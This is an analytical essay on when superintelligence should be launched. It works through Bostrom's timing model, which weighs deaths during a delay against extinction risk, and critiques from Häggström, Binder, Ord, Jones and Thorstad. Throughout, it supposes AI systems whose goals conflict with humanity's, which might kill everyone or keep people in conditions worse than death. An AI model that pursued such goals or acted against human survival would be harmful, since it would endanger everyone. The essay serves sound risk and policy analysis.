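A problem may arise before AI can give wise advice about it. If AI helps someone design a biological weapon before it can design the defence, people will have to cope without its help. Other solutions take a long time to put in place, because faster technology doesn't make officials and committees work faster. The paper mentions that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine against COVID almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Early decisions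 can also set precedents. The first rules on who owns resources in space, for instance, may be hard to change once people have invested under them.

Some agreements are possible only while the parties don't know who will benefit, so it is better to make them before finding out. For example, two countries that each have an even chance of building superintelligence first may both gladly promise to share its benefits. Once one of them has built it, that country has much less reason to promise anything.

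Delaying the technology would give people more time to reach such agreements, if they used that time. But leaving a decision to a wiser successor can also be a reason to want the technology sooner, since delay would postpone the successor's advice if that successor is a superintelligence. One way to prepare, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, is to bring forward the date when superintelligence can help.

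### Whether waiting makes people wiser

The end of legal slavery is the usual example of moral learning, but that learning was slow and did not always move forward. Aristotle mentioned people who thought slavery unjust, yet some two thousand years later European merchants were building up the transatlantic slave trade, which took about 12 million Africans from their homes. If the Greeks had left the question of slavery to the Europeans of 1700, it would have been decided by people who were no wiser about it.

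Moral progress is also hard to measure fairly. We judge the past by our own values, so history will seem to have been heading towards them, whatever they are. Stocker suspects that philosophers in a long reflection would defend their own society as Aristotle defended his. Abolition is less open to this doubt than most examples, because enslaved people had always objected, and others eventually took them seriously. But fascism and Maoism spread in the same century as the idea of universal human rights, and countries that had abolished slavery went on to build factory farms.

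Factual knowledge grows more reliably, though institutions don't always act on it. In 1974, chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could damage the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. Governments have had authoritative reports on climate change since 1990, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half. People learned a great deal in both cases. The outcomes probably differed because industry could replace the gases fairly cheaply, while giving up coal and oil would have cost powerful groups far more. Waiting for better information about AI may similarly change little if the people who would have to act on it stand to lose a lot of money.

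A pause in biology is a more encouraging case. In 1974, leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The pause was short, and they had a definite question to answer. But much of the reassurance came later, when experiments under those rules did no harm and the authorities relaxed the rules. A longer halt would have kept biologists from getting that evidence.

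## The argument that delay costs the lives of people now alive

If a technology would cure fatal diseases, delaying it means losing the people who die of those diseases in the meantime. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tries to weigh those deaths in detail against the risk that superintelligence kills everyone. He counts only people already alive, and looks for the launch date that would give them the longest or best lives on average.

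### Now or never

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. About 170,000 people die every day, and people now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Between 0.05 and 0.08 percent of such people die each year. At a constant 0.07 percent, the average remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

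Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching today then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. Even at a risk of 90 percent, people could expect 140 years on average, although nine times out of ten they would all die immediately.

The cut-off is much lower if the medical gains are modest. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the cut-off would be 67 percent.

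The 97 percent is the highest risk at which launching today is better than never launching, so it applies only when those are the only two choices. Bostrom does not mean that people should accept that much risk in general. If researchers could halve the risk by next year, launching today at anything like 97 percent would be much worse than waiting.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, which is 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a success, which is 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls steadily, so a launch after t years carries a risk of

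p(t) = p₀e^(−rt).

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, for example, each year's risk is nine-tenths of the last, and r is about 0.105. Life expectancy with a launch at time t is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p(t))/m₁.

The first part is the years people live before the launch. The second is the years after it, for those who live long enough to see the launch and then survive it. Life expectancy is highest if people wait until the risk has fallen to

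(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already below that level, they should launch at once.

The formula comes from comparing the benefit of waiting one more year with the loss from deaths during that year. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The first year of waiting lowers it to 45 percent, a gain of five percentage points. In that year, 1 person in 40 dies, and half of those people would have survived an immediate launch, so the deaths offset only about 1.25 points of the gain and waiting is clearly worthwhile. The time to stop waiting is after about 9.4 years, when the risk is down to about 19 percent. Another year would then lower it by only about two points, and the deaths would offset about as much, because most of the people who die would have survived the launch.

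A starting risk of 50 percent is in line with an estimate by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent.

From that starting point, the best wait depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If it falls by 1 percent a year, people should launch at once. If it falls by 50 percent a year, they should wait about 3.9 years, until the risk is a little over 3 percent. The longest wait, between nine and ten years, comes when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year.

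The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. When progress is very slow, a year of waiting lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, which is too little to make up for the deaths that year. When it is very fast, most of the risk is gone within a few years, so there is little reason to wait longer. Similarly, a heart patient would not wait long for a surgeon who never improves, or for one who will have mastered the operation by next month.

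The strange result that people should launch sooner because safety research is failing depends on their knowing in advance that progress will stay slow. In practice, a field that has been stuck for years may suddenly find a better method, and that possibility is a reason to wait.

The model also overstates the harm of short delays because it assumes a constant death rate. With an average of 40 years of life remaining, that rate would be 2.5 percent a year. But 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people die late in life, so most deaths among people now alive will come in later decades.

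The formula is easy to correct because the decision to stop waiting depends on the death rate at that moment. A rate of 1 percent a year is closer to what people now alive will face over the next couple of decades. At that rate, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about 17 years instead of 9.4. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is nearly eight years, whereas the original figures favored launching immediately. The deaths still count against delay, but they justify much less hurry than the original figures suggest.

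### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds several complications to the model. The table shows how many years it is best to wait when the risk starts at 50 percent, calculated from his formulas using his original death rate. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | none | 9.4 | 3.9 |
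| Future years discounted at 3% | 29 | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| Life twice as good after success | none | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Moderate risk aversion | about 4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |

Discounting means giving a year of life less weight the later it comes. Bostrom has in mind people who simply care less about the distant future, since the model already includes the chance of dying before they reach it. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97 to 44 percent.

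He concludes that discounting rarely leads to very long delays unless the rate is high. But when safety progress is slow, a rate of 3 percent, which he calls medium, changes an immediate launch to a 29-year wait.

The prospect of a better life after a successful launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people who discount the future at 3 percent should still wait about three and a half years if the risk started at 50 percent and fell by 10 percent a year. Almost everything of value would lie beyond the launch, so their only aim would be to reach it and survive it, and a short wait improves their chances. When life after launch would be much better than life now, discounting has the opposite effect from before. A higher discount rate favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the good years to start soon.

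The basic model also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He therefore uses a figure from health economics to make each extra year count for less than the one before, which makes 1,400 years about 14 times as valuable as 40.

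This still seems too tolerant of risk. Someone with those preferences would turn down the coin flip, but would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Even under the most cautious of Bostrom's three settings for this method, a person would accept a 36 percent chance of death. Many people would refuse that bet too, and for them the best wait is longer than the table shows.

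### Who gains from speed

Averaging over everyone alive hides a serious conflict of interest between old and young. If the risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the basic formula applied to individuals implies that someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year, typical of people in their late eighties, should want the launch within about four months. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a success, so a launch this year would not lengthen their life even if it went well. They should wait until they have begun to age, as long as the risk is still falling.

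Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch date than people who are comfortable and secure. They have less to lose and more to gain. A prioritarian policy, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, would therefore favour an earlier launch than a policy based on the simple average. The sick and the old have a further claim under a prioritarian policy because they cannot wait for the odds to improve.

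Poor countries have young populations, which could give them a reason to wait, but Bostrom says that their people still have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and the poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller because so many people in poor countries are children or young adults.

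A more serious problem is that the poor may not get the treatments when the rich do. Effective combination therapy for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, and ten years later most Africans who needed it still did not have it. If something similar happened after a successful launch, poor people would have shared the risk equally but waited longer for the benefit. The argument that they gain from speed depends on someone paying for their treatment, and Bostrom leaves most questions about who would benefit from superintelligence outside the scope of his paper.

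It is also unclear who counts as worst off when people stand to lose their lives. The old are worse off if we count the years people have left, but the young are if we count the years they have already lived. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the younger one should have a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time.

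A better measure may be the total length of a person's life, which treats the two patients equally. If recent medical progress continues in rich countries, people now around 80 will have the shortest total lives. Children will benefit from many more decades of progress, and people who have reached 100 have already lived longer than most children will. By this measure, giving priority to the worst off again favours speed in rich countries. Bostrom says the result is not obvious in poor countries, where many more infants die.

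### The full cup

Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that living far beyond that age adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, because pouring more into a full cup is pointless. This view supports a much later launch.

On this view, a successful launch is worth less, because most of the 1,400 years would add almost no value, though a better quality of life would still count. A failed launch would take little from old people, who have already lived 70 years, but it could take 60 years from a child. The young also count as the worst off on this view, because they cannot be sure of reaching 70. Giving priority to the worst off therefore means giving more weight to people who have reason to prefer delay.

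Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the things that usually come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing health. If medicine restored the strength of people over 70, and their friends were still alive, there would be no obvious reason for their extra years to stop being valuable. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how much they wanted to live, and a year later the surviving patients were even less willing to give up time.

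That is good evidence that many very old people want another year, but weaker evidence that they would want another thousand. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of Americans said they would not want treatments that let them live to at least 120, and 38 percent said they would. Most of them were far from old, and the hospital study suggests that people are bad at guessing what the old want. But even someone who rejects the full cup view could think that the ninth century of a life would matter less than the first. That milder view also favours a later launch, because it makes success less valuable compared with the life people already have.

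### Whether the cures would come

In an interview with The a16z Show in November 2026, Bostrom said that people might live for 1,200 to 1,400 years on average, and called this "maybe" a conservative lower bound. His reason is that superintelligence might also prevent many deaths from accidents and infections, which still kill people of 20. That makes the estimate conservative if medicine can stop ageing, but it doesn't make it more likely that medicine can. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* pointed out that he offers no clinical evidence, in the interview or the paper, that people could live for anything like 1,400 years.

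The exact number of years matters little. If success brought 700 years of life instead of 1,400, the best wait in the 10 percent case would rise only from 9.4 years to 9.7. But if it brought 60 years, because doctors could cure particular diseases but not ageing itself, the best wait would be more than 19 years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on ending ageing, or coming close to it. Cures for cancer and heart disease alone would not justify nearly as much risk.

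The argument also depends on superintelligence being the only way to get the medicine it would bring. Bostrom accepts that good treatments for ageing would change the answer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, they could delay its launch for 50 years. That delay would harm them no more than a delay of less than ten years would today.

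Some readers have complained that the paper treats this possibility as a side case when it is the most sensible alternative. They have a point, since the money and talent that would speed up superintelligence could go to research on ageing. But that research has progressed slowly, and new treatments need long trials before they reach most of the world. Anyone who relies on ageing research as a reason to delay superintelligence should want governments to spend far more on it.

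The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Some critics think a badly designed superintelligence, or one that obeyed a cruel ruler, might keep people alive in conditions worse than death. If such an outcome were as bad as success is good, a launch with even odds of either would have an average value of zero, which is worse than 40 more years of ordinary life. Nobody knows how likely these outcomes are, but including them strengthens the case for waiting if waiting makes them less likely.

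### What people want for others

Most people care about more than how long they will live. An old woman might gain from a launch this year but prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, who have many good years ahead of them in any case. Bostrom agrees, but points out that her grandchildren may want the launch sooner for her sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

That may be right for members of a family who are all alive now, but it leaves out people's wishes for those not yet born. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says that he cares about future generations and that the analysis does not account for this. His objection is fair even if only existing people count, because he exists and wants future generations to do well.

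Adding such a wish to the model makes the best wait much longer. Suppose someone cares as much about humanity's survival as about their own chance of living for 1,400 years, and assume that nothing except superintelligence threatens humanity. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, their best wait is about 17 years instead of 9.4. One reason is that if they die during the wait, humanity can still survive, so they do not lose everything they hoped for.

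Defenders of the model doubt that many people care that much, because people save little for the distant future and governments spend far more on today's citizens than on those of the next century. But someone who does little for future generations may still be horrified at the thought that there will be none. Scheffler's cancer researcher, for example, loses heart when she learns that the world will end soon after her own death.

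Steven Levy of Wired raised this objection in an interview with Bostrom, which Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes. Bostrom said that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies, as people always have. Levy replied that in the scenario people fear, nobody would be born afterwards. Bostrom said that this had always concerned him greatly, but that the paper was about "a different question" of what would be best for people alive now.

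### Consent

A surgeon needs the patient's consent to operate, even when the odds are good. Häggström criticizes the paper for not mentioning consent, which he thinks suggests an elitist attitude. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though he does not demand unanimity, because that would amount to a ban.

No such majority is apparent. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64 percent thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should until it was proven safe and controllable. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people, and the result does not show how much danger they would accept for a chance of living for centuries. Häggström guesses that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance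 of being killed in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would think the question insane.

Häggström may underestimate people's willingness to accept the gamble. People with a fatal disease often agree to dangerous operations, and more people might accept the gamble if they believed that the cures were real. Someone could also argue that people are confused about what they want and that experts should choose for them. Häggström does not reject all such paternalism, but he rejects it when it would mean a 95 percent chance that everyone dies. In the basic model, launching at once is best at that level of risk only if waiting would reduce the risk by less than about 0.06 percent a year.

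Supporters of faster development can reply that nobody has asked the dying whether they agree to wait. That is true, and a government that bans a life-saving technology for decades owes them a justification. But a dying patient who takes an untested drug risks only their own life. If the drug could also kill everyone else in town, the neighbours would rightly expect a say. Launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including children, who have the most years to lose and could not vote on it.

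Requiring consent does not determine which date people should agree to. Older people might vote for next year and younger people for 2060, and the losing side would face a risk it had rejected. Bostrom's calculations could help people decide how to vote, even if the calculations don't give anyone the right to decide for others.

### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Besides future generations, he leaves out what he calls arcane matters, such as whether we are living in a computer simulation and whether digital minds have moral status, although he thinks these are relevant. In the model, one person can set the launch date, but nobody actually controls it, and a clumsy attempt to delay it could do more harm than good. His short summary is that people should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow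 down before using it fully.

He has said that he would not, all things considered, endorse the view that only the interests of existing people matter, but that it may be part of a better view and is worth working out separately. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, in *Люди зможуть жити до 1400 років* ("People will be able to live up to 1,400 years"), reports that in the November interview he called the choice between speed and safety complicated. He said extra time could make superintelligence safer, but millions of people die in each year of delay.

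Häggström thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom deny responsibility for a reckless conclusion while readers go on repeating it. He also thinks that someone who expects superintelligence soon should be careful about which half of an argument he publishes first. A philosopher can reasonably work out what one moral view implies, and Bostrom's earlier work did the same for a view that counts future generations. But the claim about living for 1,400 years spreads much further than the caveat about whose interests Bostrom counted.

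Häggström was especially worried that the paper would encourage Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Amodei has personal reasons to care about delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But in the same essay, he calls for AI companies to slow down so that work on preventing the risks can catch up.

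## How much delay is worth when future generations count

Bostrom's timing model gives no weight to people who do not yet exist. Twenty-three years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom gave possible lives the same weight as actual ones and asked what humanity loses while it waits for better technology.

### Ten trillion lives a second

With advanced enough technology, people could settle other stars and use energy that now goes to waste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10¹⁰ people, a little more than the Earth's present population, and each person lived for a century, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. If the people were minds running on computers powered by the stars, each second would prevent about 10²⁹ lives.

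This looks like an overwhelming case for haste. But Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay loses a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. Suppose a settled civilisation could last for L years if it began today, with every year equally good. Waiting D years raises the chance of getting that far by one percentage point, to P. The wait is worthwhile if

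D < 0.01 × L / P.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If civilization could last one billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of at least 10 million years. Bostrom therefore argues that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

The justified delay depends on how long the future lasts, but even a much shorter future would justify waiting years. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10,000 years if the future lasts a million years, and ten years if it lasts only a thousand.

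A delay helps only if it raises the overall chance of survival. Waiting has its own dangers, so the longest possible delay is not necessarily the best.

### Nine years or thirty-eight

Bostrom credits a minimal model of this trade-off to Binder, who published it in 2021. Each year of waiting carries a small chance δ that something other than superintelligence ends humanity. Launching carries a risk p(t), which falls as safety work advances, and a successful launch ends all the danger. The only aim is to reach that safe state, and the chance of doing so is

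e^(−δt) × (1 − p(t)).

If the launch risk falls at a steady rate r, this chance is highest when people launch at a risk of

δ/(δ + r).

Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, so that r is about 0.105. The tolerable risk is then about 1 percent. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent, it takes roughly 38 years to fall to that level. Waiting that long raises the chance of success, counting both dangers, from 50 percent to about 95 percent.

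With the same starting risk and the same rate of safety progress, the best wait for people now alive was 9.4 years. This answer and Binder's come from the same formula, but Binder's version replaces the yearly death rate of 1 in 40 with a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 1,000, and sets the rate after a successful launch to zero. The second change alone would shorten the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Nearly all of the gap comes from the first change. People who die during the delay lose everything the launch could have given them, but humanity survives their deaths, so Binder's version doesn't count them as a loss.

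Each date falls short by the other standard. Launching after 9.4 years would give humanity about an 81 percent chance of success, about 15 points less than it could have had. On Bostrom's assumptions, waiting 38 years would give people now alive an average of about 565 more years, compared with about 910 if they launched after 9.4 years. An immediate launch would give them 700, even with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone who cares only about the life expectancy of existing people should therefore prefer an immediate launch to a 38-year wait.

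The table compares the best waits at different rates of safety progress, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | 170 years |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |

The two views differ by only a few years if safety work is fast, but if it is slow, one favours launching today and the other favours waiting longer than anyone now alive will live. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same basic condition in a model of an AI company and notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

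The background hazard is just as uncertain, and it depends on when the pause begins. A long wait makes much more sense before dangerous AI systems exist than after, because in Gan's model a pause in development does not end the danger from systems already in use. Gan examines a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk from each leading company at a level such as 1 percent a month. If waiting carried that much danger, or about 12 percent a year, and the launch risk fell by only 10 percent a year from 50 percent, then launching at once would be best even for humanity's survival.

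Whoever controls the launch date may also assume a different yearly risk of catastrophe during the delay. A government that cared only about its own country, and put the country's chance of being destroyed in war at 1 percent a year, would wait 17 years and launch at a risk of about 9 percent.

### When bringing progress forward helps

Bostrom's figure of ten trillion lives lost per second of delay assumes that the future ends on a fixed date, so every year of delay is a year lost. Ord considers what follows if that date is not fixed.

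Bringing all progress forward by a year means skipping a year like this one. If humanity ends on a date that progress doesn't change, such as when the sun burns out or an asteroid hits, people gain a later and perhaps much better year in exchange. If humanity ends through its own weapons, exhausted resources or growing bureaucracy, the end also comes a year sooner, and nothing replaces the skipped year. Ord compares that loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

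Economists often miss the problem because their models assume that progress continues forever. Each generation can then enjoy what the next one would have had, and there is no final generation to lose out. Ord finds this uncomfortably similar to a Ponzi scheme.

Ord does not say which kind of ending is likelier, and stresses that he is not arguing against progress. But a small chance of a fixed end could be enough to favour moving forward. If a year of life now is worth 1, a year at the end is worth 50, and the chance of a fixed end is π, then advancing everything by a year is worth

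50π − 1

on average. This is positive if π is above 2 percent. Delaying everything by a year has the opposite value, so it would usually be a mistake for anyone who expects the distant future to be far better than the present.

These gains and losses are still tiny compared with a change in the risk of extinction. If the future could last a billion years, a change of one percentage point in that risk is worth 10 million years, while moving all of progress by a year gains or loses about a year. A delay therefore matters mainly if it changes the order in which things arrive. Postponing superintelligence while safety research and treaties continue would do this, but postponing everything, including safety research, would not. Ord calls changing the order differential progress, and thinks it might mean promoting moral and institutional progress while delaying some technology.

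### Jones on growth and extinction

Counting future generations does not always favour caution, because they might also benefit from the technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones made up the extinction rate as an illustration.

The best policy is to use the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the extinction rate in this case. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six years of consumption at roughly $40,000 a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them.

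How fast well-being rises with consumption depends on what economists call risk aversion. At a value of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. At a value of 2, well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the AI carries a 2 percent risk of extinction a year instead of 1 percent, they should not use it in either case.

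The number of future people makes no difference to these results, because every generation shares both the gain and the risk. In Jones's model, people who stop using the AI permanently give up the extra growth for themselves and all their descendants. Bostrom's argument gives future people far more weight because it compares reaching the same future sooner or later.

Jones also calculates the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting for AI's benefits if the alternative is never to use it. The next table gives these risks in percent. "Unlimited wealth" means that consumption immediately becomes infinite. The longer lives come from halving the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

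| Risk aversion | Fast growth | Fast growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 | 57 | 93 | 95 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 29 | 7.1 | 30 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 27 | 2.6 | 27 |

For someone with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because well-being in any given year has an upper limit that wealth cannot raise. A longer life is worth a much larger risk, since each extra year adds a full year of well-being.

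At a risk aversion of 2 and with unlimited wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not lengthen lives, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if it does. This is because ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually make later generations rich without AI. Only AI lowers the death rate in the model, so refusing it denies longer lives to every generation.

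That assumption seems much too strong. If other research could halve death rates within a century, refusing AI would delay longer lives by a century rather than prevent them, and a patient planner would accept far less risk. Jones also leaves out safety research, and says it may be best to wait for as long as the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024), in "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk", extended the model to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. The published results on pausing contained a coding error. With the corrected code, a pause is best under some assumptions.

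### People who may never exist

Many people think a possible person loses nothing by never being born. If they are right, the ten trillion lives a second should not be counted, and most of the reason to wait 38 years is gone.

Bostrom examined this view in 2003. If it is right, extinction would be bad mainly because each living person would lose about 40 years of life, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. But if people now alive had even a 1 percent chance of living long enough to share in the settlement of space, they might have an enormous amount to gain. Both they and humanity would have to survive, so they would need to balance safety against speed. Bostrom's 2026 paper quantifies his 2003 conclusion.

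Governments can justify much more work on safety without settling this dispute. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say that democratic governments cannot use a prominent argument from future generations to guide policy, because it would require reducing existential risk even if people now alive had to make extreme sacrifices. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI. The values that policymakers place on a life imply that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing.

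Someone who gives no weight to possible future people can support a large safety budget and still reject a delay of several decades. Spending on safety might also narrow their disagreement with those who do count future people, since the best waiting times under the two views are closer together when safety work is fast.

### Discounting the future

Discounting weakens the case for long delay more than almost any other change. If well-being counts for 1 percent less each year, an endless future is worth as much as 100 undiscounted years. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about one year instead of 10 million years. In Binder's model, if nearly all the value comes after the launch, the discount rate has the same effect as extra background hazard. A discount rate of 3 percent a year reduces the best wait from 38 years to seven and a half.

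Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject discounting of this kind, and Ord describes an argument for progress as robbing tomorrow to pay for today if it relies on impatience. It is hard to see why a child's pain should matter less because the child is born in 2150. The chance that the child will never be born is a good reason to give 2150 less weight, but the background hazard already accounts for that chance.

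### How long and how good the future will be

Harris's *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that reducing existential risk is worth less when the risks are severe, because a civilisation that survives this century may not survive the next. If the risk were 20 percent every century, humanity would last about five centuries on average, and reducing this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of only about five years.

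The usual reply is that the danger is temporary and that a successful transition would end it, as Binder's model assumes. But people who reject that assumption also lose a reason to launch superintelligence. If it did nothing about other dangers, launching it would add a risk without removing any, and only its other benefits could justify the launch.

The future might also be long but not good. Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living. He considers this a weak assumption because most people think even present lives are. If every future year were half as good as he supposes, a gain of one percentage point in the chance of survival would still be worth a delay of 10 million years, because the years lost to the delay would also be worth half as much. If the future were bad on balance, for instance because people spread factory farming to other planets, improving the chance of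 survival would no longer be a reason for delay. But there would be no reason to hurry either, and waiting could still be worthwhile if people used the time to improve their values.

Superintelligent machines might also kill humanity and then build a flourishing civilisation of their own. *Astronomical Waste* defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include them. Nobody knows whether such machines would be conscious or have lives worth living. Suppose half of the launches that kill humanity lead to a future as good as ours would have been. For someone who cares only about the total good in the future, the starting risk then falls from 50 percent to 25, and the best wait falls from 38 years to 31. The best wait for people now alive stays the same, because the machines would still kill them.

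### Small chances of enormous gains

When the future is astronomically large, even a tiny chance of saving it seems to outweigh everything else. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom values a reduction in existential risk of "one millionth of one percentage point" at no less than 100 million lives, which requires a future of at least 10¹⁶ lives. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he felt extremely uneasy at the thought of politicians taking such a claim literally. It could appear to justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive.

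The objection is strong against asking others to make great sacrifices for a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, but much weaker against delaying superintelligence if the launch risk is anywhere near 50 percent. In the example where the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the first year of waiting lowers it from 50 to 45 percent.

Later years of delay reduce the risk by less, but they can still be worthwhile without astronomical numbers of future people. After 30 years, one more year would lower the launch risk from about 2.1 to 1.9 percent and, allowing for the background hazard, raise humanity's chance of success by roughly 1 in 900. At the present rate, about 62 million people would die during that year. Even if a launch would have saved all of them, waiting would save more lives on average if humanity's survival protected more than about 54 billion present and future people.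 At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, it would take about 350 years to reach that number.

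## Whether the present can be held still

In Binder's model, a 38-year wait makes sense if the combined risk from all other dangers stays at 0.1 percent a year. The real figure may be higher or lower, and it may change during the wait. The case for prolonging the present depends on how dangerous it is to stay in it and how much of what people value about it would remain in forty years.

### The time of perils

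Sagan imagined the same history unfolding on many planets. Intelligent creatures discover science and soon become able to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what they may do and come through safely, while others perish. He thought humanity had reached the dangerous stage because its power had grown faster than its wisdom.

Ord took up this view in his book *The Precipice* (2020) and put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He gave natural dangers such as asteroids only 1 chance in 10,000 over a century, and climate change 1 in 1,000. Much of the rest came from engineered pandemics and from AI whose goals conflict with ours. Spread evenly over 80 years, one in six is about 0.23 percent a year. The risk would be lower in a world that stood still, because much of Ord's estimate comes from technologies that nobody had built when he wrote.

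As Thorstad argues, a high estimate of present danger supports large gains from reducing it only if the danger will soon end. The simplest model in *High risk, low reward* gives every century the same value v and the same risk r, so that the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20 percent every century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth only a tenth of a century.

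The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent a century after that. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries. If the perilous period lasts ten centuries, the same effort is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, the effort is again worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day. The one whose danger lasts a weekend should do everything possible to survive, while the one whose danger lasts a year will almost certainly die and might as well enjoy the time left.

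A delay that prolongs the perilous period therefore destroys some of the value it was supposed to protect. This is a serious problem if the delay lasts several centuries, but a much smaller one if it lasts ten years and makes leaving that period safer.

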